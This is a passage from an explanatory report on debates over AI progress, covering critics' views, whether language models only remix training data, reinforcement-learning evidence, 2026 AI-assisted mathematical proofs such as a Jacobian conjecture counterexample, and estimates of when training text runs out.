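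Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, responded to the Riemann proof two days after its announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone.

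Marcus puts more weight on the tools they used. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and drew on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that many people built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. The proof runs to 17 million lines, according to Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Marcus adds that nobody has yet drawn any general lessons from the proof about how to do mathematics.

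He compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little else. This is the weakest part of his case. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software. His argument about tools is much stronger, because it gives a specific reason why success in mathematics might not carry over.

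Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks AI needs to learn from its own experience. As 金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he argues that language models learn to behave as people do but have no goals. In his view, without a reward they cannot tell whether an action went well, so they can pass on human knowledge but cannot add to it. This describes pretraining better than current models as a whole, since developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning. Sutton himself cites AlphaProof, a system that learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems, as evidence that learning from experience works. The proofs of autumn 2026 could therefore support his general theory while counting against his claim that today's leading models can't find anything new.

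His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that models stop learning when training ends, while the world keeps changing and is far too complex for anyone to simulate in advance. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the lab's aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb.

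Sutton and LeCun both want AI that learns by interacting with the world, but they propose different designs. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports Sutton's view that the industry is wrong to treat world models as simulators of low-level physics. Sutton says a proper model should answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" His own design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), which he admits nobody can build yet, would have the agent set itself smaller problems, learn a skill for solving each, and combine those skills to plan in large steps.

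Sutton is not sceptical of superintelligence itself. He thinks general intelligence may take 5, 10 or 20 years, and in an interview in 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he cited 2040 as the industry's median estimate, with a range from 2030 to 2060. The early end of that range is not far from the first group's dates.

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the terms of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since it was coined for a grant proposal in the 1950s. Using it for protein prediction, chess programs, translation and face matching, she argues, suggests that one technology can do them all. She also calls it an unfounded assumption that a computer could learn or be intelligent, which casts doubt on link 1. In August 2026, Bender and Muldowney (2026) were still calling language models "synthetic text extruding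 machines" in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*. Both pieces predate the Riemann proof. Her history is a useful warning about the term, but it doesn't settle what a particular system can do, and a single model that both proves theorems and writes software is harder to dismiss as marketing.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same variety of technologies. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he points out that the systems that beat people at games, predict protein structures and drive cars have very little to do with language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI in general.

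If this group is right, the next two years should bring more major successes in mathematics and code, continued unreliability elsewhere, and robots that improve only as new methods appear. The group's arguments also suggest tests, though the group doesn't always present them that way. LeCun would have trouble explaining a language model that could run an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus would have trouble explaining a discovery comparable to those in mathematics if it came in a field without proof checkers and without an expert's guidance. Sutton would have trouble explaining a deployed model that kept learning from its own mistakes. Probably no benchmark would change Bender's mind, because she objects to what people take benchmarks to measure.

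### Fast progress, slower change

The third position draws heavily on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people and institutions absorb, not as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean "minor", as some readers assume.

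Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the view in a year of rapid AI progress. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They place themselves on a chart whose axes are how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously that person takes the obstacles in its way.

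Kapoor and colleagues place people who take only AI's potential seriously in one quadrant. These people expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and they include many heads of AI companies and, surprisingly, some of the industry's harshest critics. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. They are good at spotting obstacles but can end up defending them for their own sake, as when they resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people are in the "missing quadrant", which takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

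Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing institutions replies that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct but should start the discussion instead of ending it. They want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

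Kapoor and colleagues take the feedback loop in link 3 seriously and are testing it. Most evaluations of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with results that are easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. Their project CRUX asks agents to carry out open-ended research and gives the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who unambiguously rejected the papers in the first round. They will repeat the exercise with newer models. In effect, they would treat regular acceptance by the reviewers as an early warning that AI was starting to do AI research on its own.

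Dan Williams reaches a similar position from philosophy and calls it "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic's doubts are about speed and scale. Such a sceptic does not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stall, or suppose that human abilities have mysterious mechanisms that no machine could copy. In effect, this position accepts link 1 and does not claim that link 2 is false.

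One of his general reasons is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The first group predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history, and most such predictions fail. But a low starting estimate can rise quickly. Someone who gives the prediction a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false, should raise their estimate to about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 80%. Starting low is therefore a reason to ask for good evidence, and the conclusion depends on how strong METR's findings and the mathematical results are.

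Williams is sympathetic to the sceptical arguments but concedes that none he knows of is a "knockdown" argument. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the first group might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. This weakens the case for using scepticism as a reason to do nothing, because even a 10% chance of the changes the AI Futures Project describes would give governments good reason to prepare for them.

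### Where the three really part

The sharpest disagreement is over how much of AI research a computer can check. Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect AI to do best where results are easy to verify. Yudkowsky counts AI research as that kind of work, while Marcus thinks verification is difficult almost everywhere outside mathematics. AI research includes both kinds of work. A test can quickly show whether new code runs faster, but deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time takes judgement. CRUX's reviewers were assessing work that requires such judgement.

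LeCun and Sutton also disagree with the first group about what happens if present methods fall short. They assume that people will have to find the missing idea, but an AI that is good enough at research might find it first. Language models could then lead to superintelligence even if they never reach it themselves. So the dispute is less about whether today's systems can become superintelligent than about whether they can help invent what comes next.

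Kapoor and colleagues differ from the first group mainly over obstacles outside the laboratory. If a model produced a thousand promising drugs, the two groups could still disagree about whether patients would get them in two years or fifteen. The first group expects a sufficiently capable system to find ways around the delays, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the delays to last until people shorten them.

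The three positions lead to different advice. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, while LeCun sees no reason for one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence.

The first group has made the riskiest predictions. If leading companies still need people to choose and interpret their experiments at the end of 2027, its central forecast will have failed, and neither of the other groups will be surprised. If those companies could do without their researchers by then, LeCun and Sutton would have to explain how an approach they consider a dead end had produced that result. Kapoor and colleagues would have to give up their doubts about self-improvement, but they could still be right about the hospitals.

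## Whether models only remix their training data

LeCun's remark in Seoul that current AI merely replays knowledge people have accumulated is one version of the most familiar objection to link 2. The strong form of the objection is that a model trained on human writing can never go beyond that writing. A weaker form is that models can produce new results, but only where people have already left plenty of ideas to combine, so AI would be useful to science without ever leading it. People use "remixing" to mean at least four things, and each implies a different limit on what models can do.

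| Meaning | How the model works | What it should never do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | It reproduces passages it has seen | Answer a question that nobody has answered |
| Interpolating | It fills the gaps between similar examples | Solve problems unlike any in its training |
| Recombining | It joins known ideas in new ways | Introduce an idea that isn't built from existing ones |
| Capped imitation | It does what people do, at best as well as they do it | Beat the best of the people it learned from |

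Models do sometimes copy their training data, so the dispute is over whether they can do more. The claim that they only remix can also be false in one sense and true in another. For example, a chess program could beat every human player, and so exceed the supposed cap of human skill, without adding a new idea to chess.

### Where the parrot came from

Many people who make this objection call a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, based on probabilities about how words combine and without reference to meaning.

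Bender, Gebru and colleagues start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, they argue, so a model trained on it has no access to the meanings. Its output seems coherent because readers automatically imagine a speaker who intends to tell them something. Bender and her colleagues also discounted high scores on tests of language understanding, because other researchers had shown that models were exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

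Much of the paper is about harm. It warns that web text over-represents some groups and their prejudices, that developers collect more data than they can document, and that fluent text nobody is accountable for will mislead people. Those warnings can be right whether or not models can discover anything new.

The models of that period, such as GPT-3, learned mainly by predicting text. Reinforcement learning has since added a signal from outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. "Haphazardly" is therefore a poor description of how a model trained this way arrives at working code, though whether the signal gives the model "meaning" in the paper's sense is a philosophical question.

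### Why imitation doesn't cap skill

The goal of predicting human text doesn't limit a language model to human skill, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97". Its author could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read only "8,633 is the product of" must factor the number to predict what follows. Similarly, a chemist copies a measurement from an instrument, while a model needs to know some chemistry to predict it. Perfect prediction of human text would therefore take abilities that no human author has, though training may never get a model that far.

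Training a model to predict also rewards it for predicting mistakes. If a weak chess player is about to blunder, the best prediction is the blunder. A model can therefore play worse than its training would allow. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple way to bring out the better play.

Their theory begins with a result in favour of the cap. Suppose a model learns from *k* players, and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the average quality of each player's moves. A model that copies the mixture exactly chooses each move as often as the players do, so its own quality is

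(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) ÷ *k*

and an average can't exceed the highest number in it. The way round this is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice. Near zero, the model always plays the move it considers most probable. Imagine a position with one good move and six bad ones, where each player finds the good move 40% of the time and plays each bad one 10% of the time. An exact copy also finds the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model finds it every time, because the good move is the commonest single choice. In effect, the players have voted.

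To test this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess, which gives new players a rating of 1500. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The training data contained the moves as text, with no board and no rules. The researchers then rated the models in games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

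The third model's failure shows a limit of voting, which removes only the errors that people don't share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The moves in the third model's data were less varied, which fits this explanation. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. So the experiment refutes the general claim that imitators can't beat their sources, but it provides little evidence about whether they can beat the best people.

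Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a larger effect with made-up facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made different errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. They also describe how a model could answer questions that no individual expert can, just by recombining facts from different people. If one person knows where a woman was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model that learned from both might name the river.

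DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 and gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games to imitate. It played against itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. It became far better at chess than Stockfish, then the strongest engine, which was already far better than any person. So a learning system can surpass human skill without human demonstrations. But a board game provides unlimited practice and a clear winner, so AlphaZero doesn't settle whether the same kind of training can take a language model beyond what it learned from text.

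### What reinforcement learning adds

In 2025 researchers argued over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use abilities it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

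pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. A model that can never solve it scores zero for every *k*. Pass@*k* therefore measures how reliable a model is when *k* is small, and roughly what it can do at all when *k* is large.

Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models used in the mathematics tests had been through pretraining only. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the larger base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

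For example, suppose a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each, and training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5% to 45%, yet with 256 attempts the base model solves both problems and the trained model only one. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also read a base model's reasoning on 25 very hard questions it had got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as people then practised it, made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

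Later work supports much of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a base model together with its trained counterpart on 120 competition problems. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next words, at about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote everything else. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% alone.

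But in other experiments, training did add abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so no model could have seen it. On one family of problems, their starting model failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then it suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them. After training, it solved 100% of the test problems.

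Two papers from June 2026 also found gains at large *k*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports higher pass@256 after training that gave a model hints on problems at the edge of its ability. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a partly trained model could solve when researchers applied it directly, but only made the model more consistent when they first trained it on worked solutions.

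So reinforcement learning can add abilities, though there is good evidence that it often doesn't for small models and common methods. The distinction between adding an ability and improving an existing one is also less sharp than it sounds. Yue, Chen and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. Suppose a proof requires 200 good choices in a row. A model that makes each one correctly 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that to 99%, the model succeeds about 13% of the time, so in practice it has gained a proof that it could previously produce only in principle.

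### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models only remix their training data, because nobody has published the answers and anyone with enough skill can check a proposed one. The results were still modest in May 2025. By then, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians had tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any single result.

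A year later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. In September OpenAI announced that another internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for how fluids move can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that Navier–Stokes was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

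On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, "for now", the year's most important in his field. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of certain products of the table's entries, and the determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Proving this requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

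The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. It says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof followed in November.

The people checking the 17-million-line proof had to confirm that it proves the right statement, as well as that each step is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version that experts had already vetted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These checks matter here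 because it is far easier to write something that resembles a proof than to write one, and fluent writing doesn't affect a proof checker's result. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by a human author appeared on the day of the announcement, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

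Copying can't explain these results unless someone had already solved the problems without announcing it. The claim that models can't surpass the people who wrote their training data also fails, at least in mathematics, because the best mathematicians had tried for decades to solve several of these problems and failed.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The clearest and shortest case is the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around a point. If the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point, because no two nearby inputs give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are. This is easy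 to prove with one variable, because a curve whose slope never changes is a straight line. The conjecture is false with three variables.

Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample in July 2026 in a casual post on X, which gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The map takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns three others:

- first: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
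- second: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

To check it, start with the input (0, 0, −1/4). Almost everything vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and the outputs are:

- first: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

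The two different inputs give the same output, as does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The remaining step is to calculate the determinant by routine algebra. Every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, leaving −2. A good undergraduate could do all of this in an afternoon.

The map is hard to find, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The formulas have degree seven, which means that up to seven variables, counting repeats, multiply together in one term. The determinant of such a map can have degree 18, which in three variables allows 1,330 terms. All but the constant must cancel, which makes 1,329 conditions (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 in total. With so many more conditions than coefficients, mathematicians would normally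 have no reason to expect a solution.

Trying every possibility would not be a realistic way to find this map. Its largest coefficient is 12, and if each of the 360 coefficients could be any whole number from −12 to 12, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ maps to test, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A search could succeed only with some guidance about which maps to try.

Mathematicians later worked out why the map behaves as it does. Tao starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear part, so three different inputs lead to the same output. Near any one of these inputs, though, it is clear which factor is which, so the map is locally reversible. Surprisingly, a carefully chosen slice of this larger space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao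 says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that last step. All the ingredients are standard, but people who knew them had failed to combine them in this way.

### The replies that remain

A sceptic can accept all these results and still call them remixes, for example by arguing that they came from brute force because AI companies can afford an enormous number of attempts. The Jacobian numbers rule out blind search, and no amount of trying examples could prove VP ≠ VNP. But models can try many approaches and discard those that fail a check, which is an advantage in mathematics that may not be available in other fields.

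The reply that a human guided the model is stronger in some cases than in others. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier case and steered Claude towards one where two ideas looked likely to combine, but Claude suggested a key step near the end. The Jacobian question also came from a person. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checked the map with a second proof system, notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

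Torres cites Quanta Magazine's report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Guidance therefore explains very little of those results, though it explains part of the Riemann proof. Even there, the model must have added something, because expert number theorists had been guiding themselves and each other for more than a century without finding a proof.

The sceptic might say instead that the models used known techniques, which is largely true. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's August result relied on decades of earlier research. For Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine describes how Hou and Luo simulated fluid in a cylinder in 2013 to find a way a simpler set of equations might break down.

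However, human mathematicians also recombine known ideas. Andrew Wiles built his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on decades of other people's results, and no one calls it a remix. If "recombining known ideas" can include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it isn't much of a limit. A field with 1,000 useful ideas has about 166 million ways to choose three of them, nearly all worthless, and the skill lies in finding the few that work. People who made the weaker form of the objection expected AI to run short of good combinations, but the 2026 results suggest there are many more than people thought.

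The last reply is that nobody can learn anything from such proofs. Alpöge's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

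Some AI proofs can be understood, however. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". It is reasonable to complain about an unreadable proof, but the theorem is still true, and the system can prove such theorems whether or not people follow the argument.

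### How hard novelty is to establish

Novelty is unusually easy to judge in mathematics, because there is a public record of failed attempts to solve famous open problems. Biology often has no such record. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

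Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

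If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, the most likely explanation is that two groups found the same thing independently, which happens often in science when several people search the same databases. The agents would then have made a real discovery, though someone else made it first. But an outsider can't confirm that the discovery was independent without knowing what was in the training data, what users had typed and what Anthropic's staff told the agents to look for. A similar problem arose in mathematics, where rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof circulated before its announcement. OpenAI denied them.

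The dispute is a reason to be cautious about any single claim of AI discovery, especially one from the company selling the model. It doesn't support the general claim that models only remix their training data, because a hidden source for one result wouldn't show that the other results had one.

### Whether models can produce new concepts

Of the four meanings, copying and the cap have failed as general claims, and interpolation is little better supported. In Sun, Cao and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write programs in an unfamiliar language from its own attempts, although the test problems belonged to the same family as the training problems. It is also hard to name the examples that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lie between, and answering "all of number theory" turns the claim into one about recombination.

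The remaining claim is that models recombine ideas but never originate them. People had posed all the problems of 2026 and defined the terms used in them. Some of the greatest advances in mathematics instead introduced new concepts. Évariste Galois, for example, studied the symmetries among equations' solutions to explain which equations can be solved by a formula, and later mathematicians used the idea of a group of symmetries throughout mathematics and physics. No AI system is yet known to have introduced a concept that people have adopted so widely.

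Some experiments point the same way. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that their trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of skills, but did badly on problems that needed a new kind of solution. *OMEGA* tested this in mathematics, and after reinforcement learning the models still scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. But both studies date from 2025, and the problems of 2026 were far harder than any in them, so the studies are weak evidence about the best current models.

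The claim about concepts therefore holds only for what AI has done so far. This is much narrower than the original objection, and it may matter less than it seems to, since a machine could surpass every human scientist at solving problems before it changed the way people think about them. People have also had little time to look for new concepts in AI's work. Mathematicians took decades to appreciate Galois's idea, and the Riemann proof is about two weeks old. If it contains a new concept, it may take years for anyone to extract it from 17 million lines of code.

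Two observations would help settle the matter. The first is whether mathematicians start using definitions that first appeared in an AI proof to solve other problems. The second is whether a model trained only on text written before a known conceptual breakthrough, such as general relativity, can reach it. That experiment would also remove most doubts about hidden sources, provided no later material had slipped into the data. If strong models kept failing at it while continuing to solve famous problems, the sceptics would have found a real limit.

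## Whether training data will run out

Even a model that can go beyond human writing must first learn from a great deal of it, and the supply is limited. Another objection to link 2 is based on this limit. Its strong form is that AI ability will level off once developers have used all the useful text. Its weaker form is that progress will slow as text becomes scarce, and that abilities will stay uneven because people have recorded some kinds of work far better than others.

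### Why larger models need more text

The objection comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. Both shrink as the model and its training data grow, but more and more slowly.

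Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best split, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more text. The experiments gave nearly equal values for α and β, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same for every budget. That ratio is about 20. A model with twice as many parameters therefore needs twice as much text and four times as much computing power.

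The original fit contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a chart and found that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although two other methods in the same paper gave about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula agrees with the rule of 20:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ *N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2,085.43 ÷ *D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

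The table applies it to two DeepMind models and to a hypothetical one trained on 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of how much usable public text exists.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
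| All usable public text | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 0.013 | 0.011 | 1.84 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same computing power to train. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens of text would be enough to train an imaginary model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion operations, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸. After that, developers could add parameters but no new text, and the loss could never fall below about 1.83. *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that adding parameters would bring gains equivalent to at most about 100 times more computing power before levelling off.

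The formula predicts only loss on text, so it doesn't cover what a model learns from a proof checker or a set of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 is best only for a fixed training budget. Developers often "overtrain" a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and this uses up the supply of text sooner.

### How much text there is

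The estimate of 300 trillion tokens comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022 and later revised with data up to 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and assumed four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. They expect only 10% to 40% of web text to be worth keeping, but a model can usefully train on the same text several times, so they multiply the supply by up to five. For example, keeping a quarter of the 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives about 380 trillion.

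Epoch AI's 90% interval is wide, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) suggests 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text before any repetition. Both estimates are well above the 20 to 30 trillion tokens that LeCun called nearly all the public text on the internet.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training sets would match the supply of text in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining models by a factor of five would move the date to 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 would move it to 2025. In 2022 they had estimated the supply of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and so forecast that it would run out by 2024, which proved wrong. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than books and papers do,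 and that repeating text does little harm. So the supply of useful text depends partly on how well developers can filter and reuse it.

The text has lasted at least as well as the revised forecast implied. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 2026. Between these models, training sets grew about 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.4 times in the years before the forecast. From 33 trillion, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 at the faster rate and around 2032 at the slower one. These dates are rough because some developers keep their token counts secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

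Growth may have slowed because good text is getting harder to find, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI publication Transformer, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance. Published token counts only about doubled in the two years in which models advanced to proving famous conjectures, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than more text.

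### Training on the output of other models

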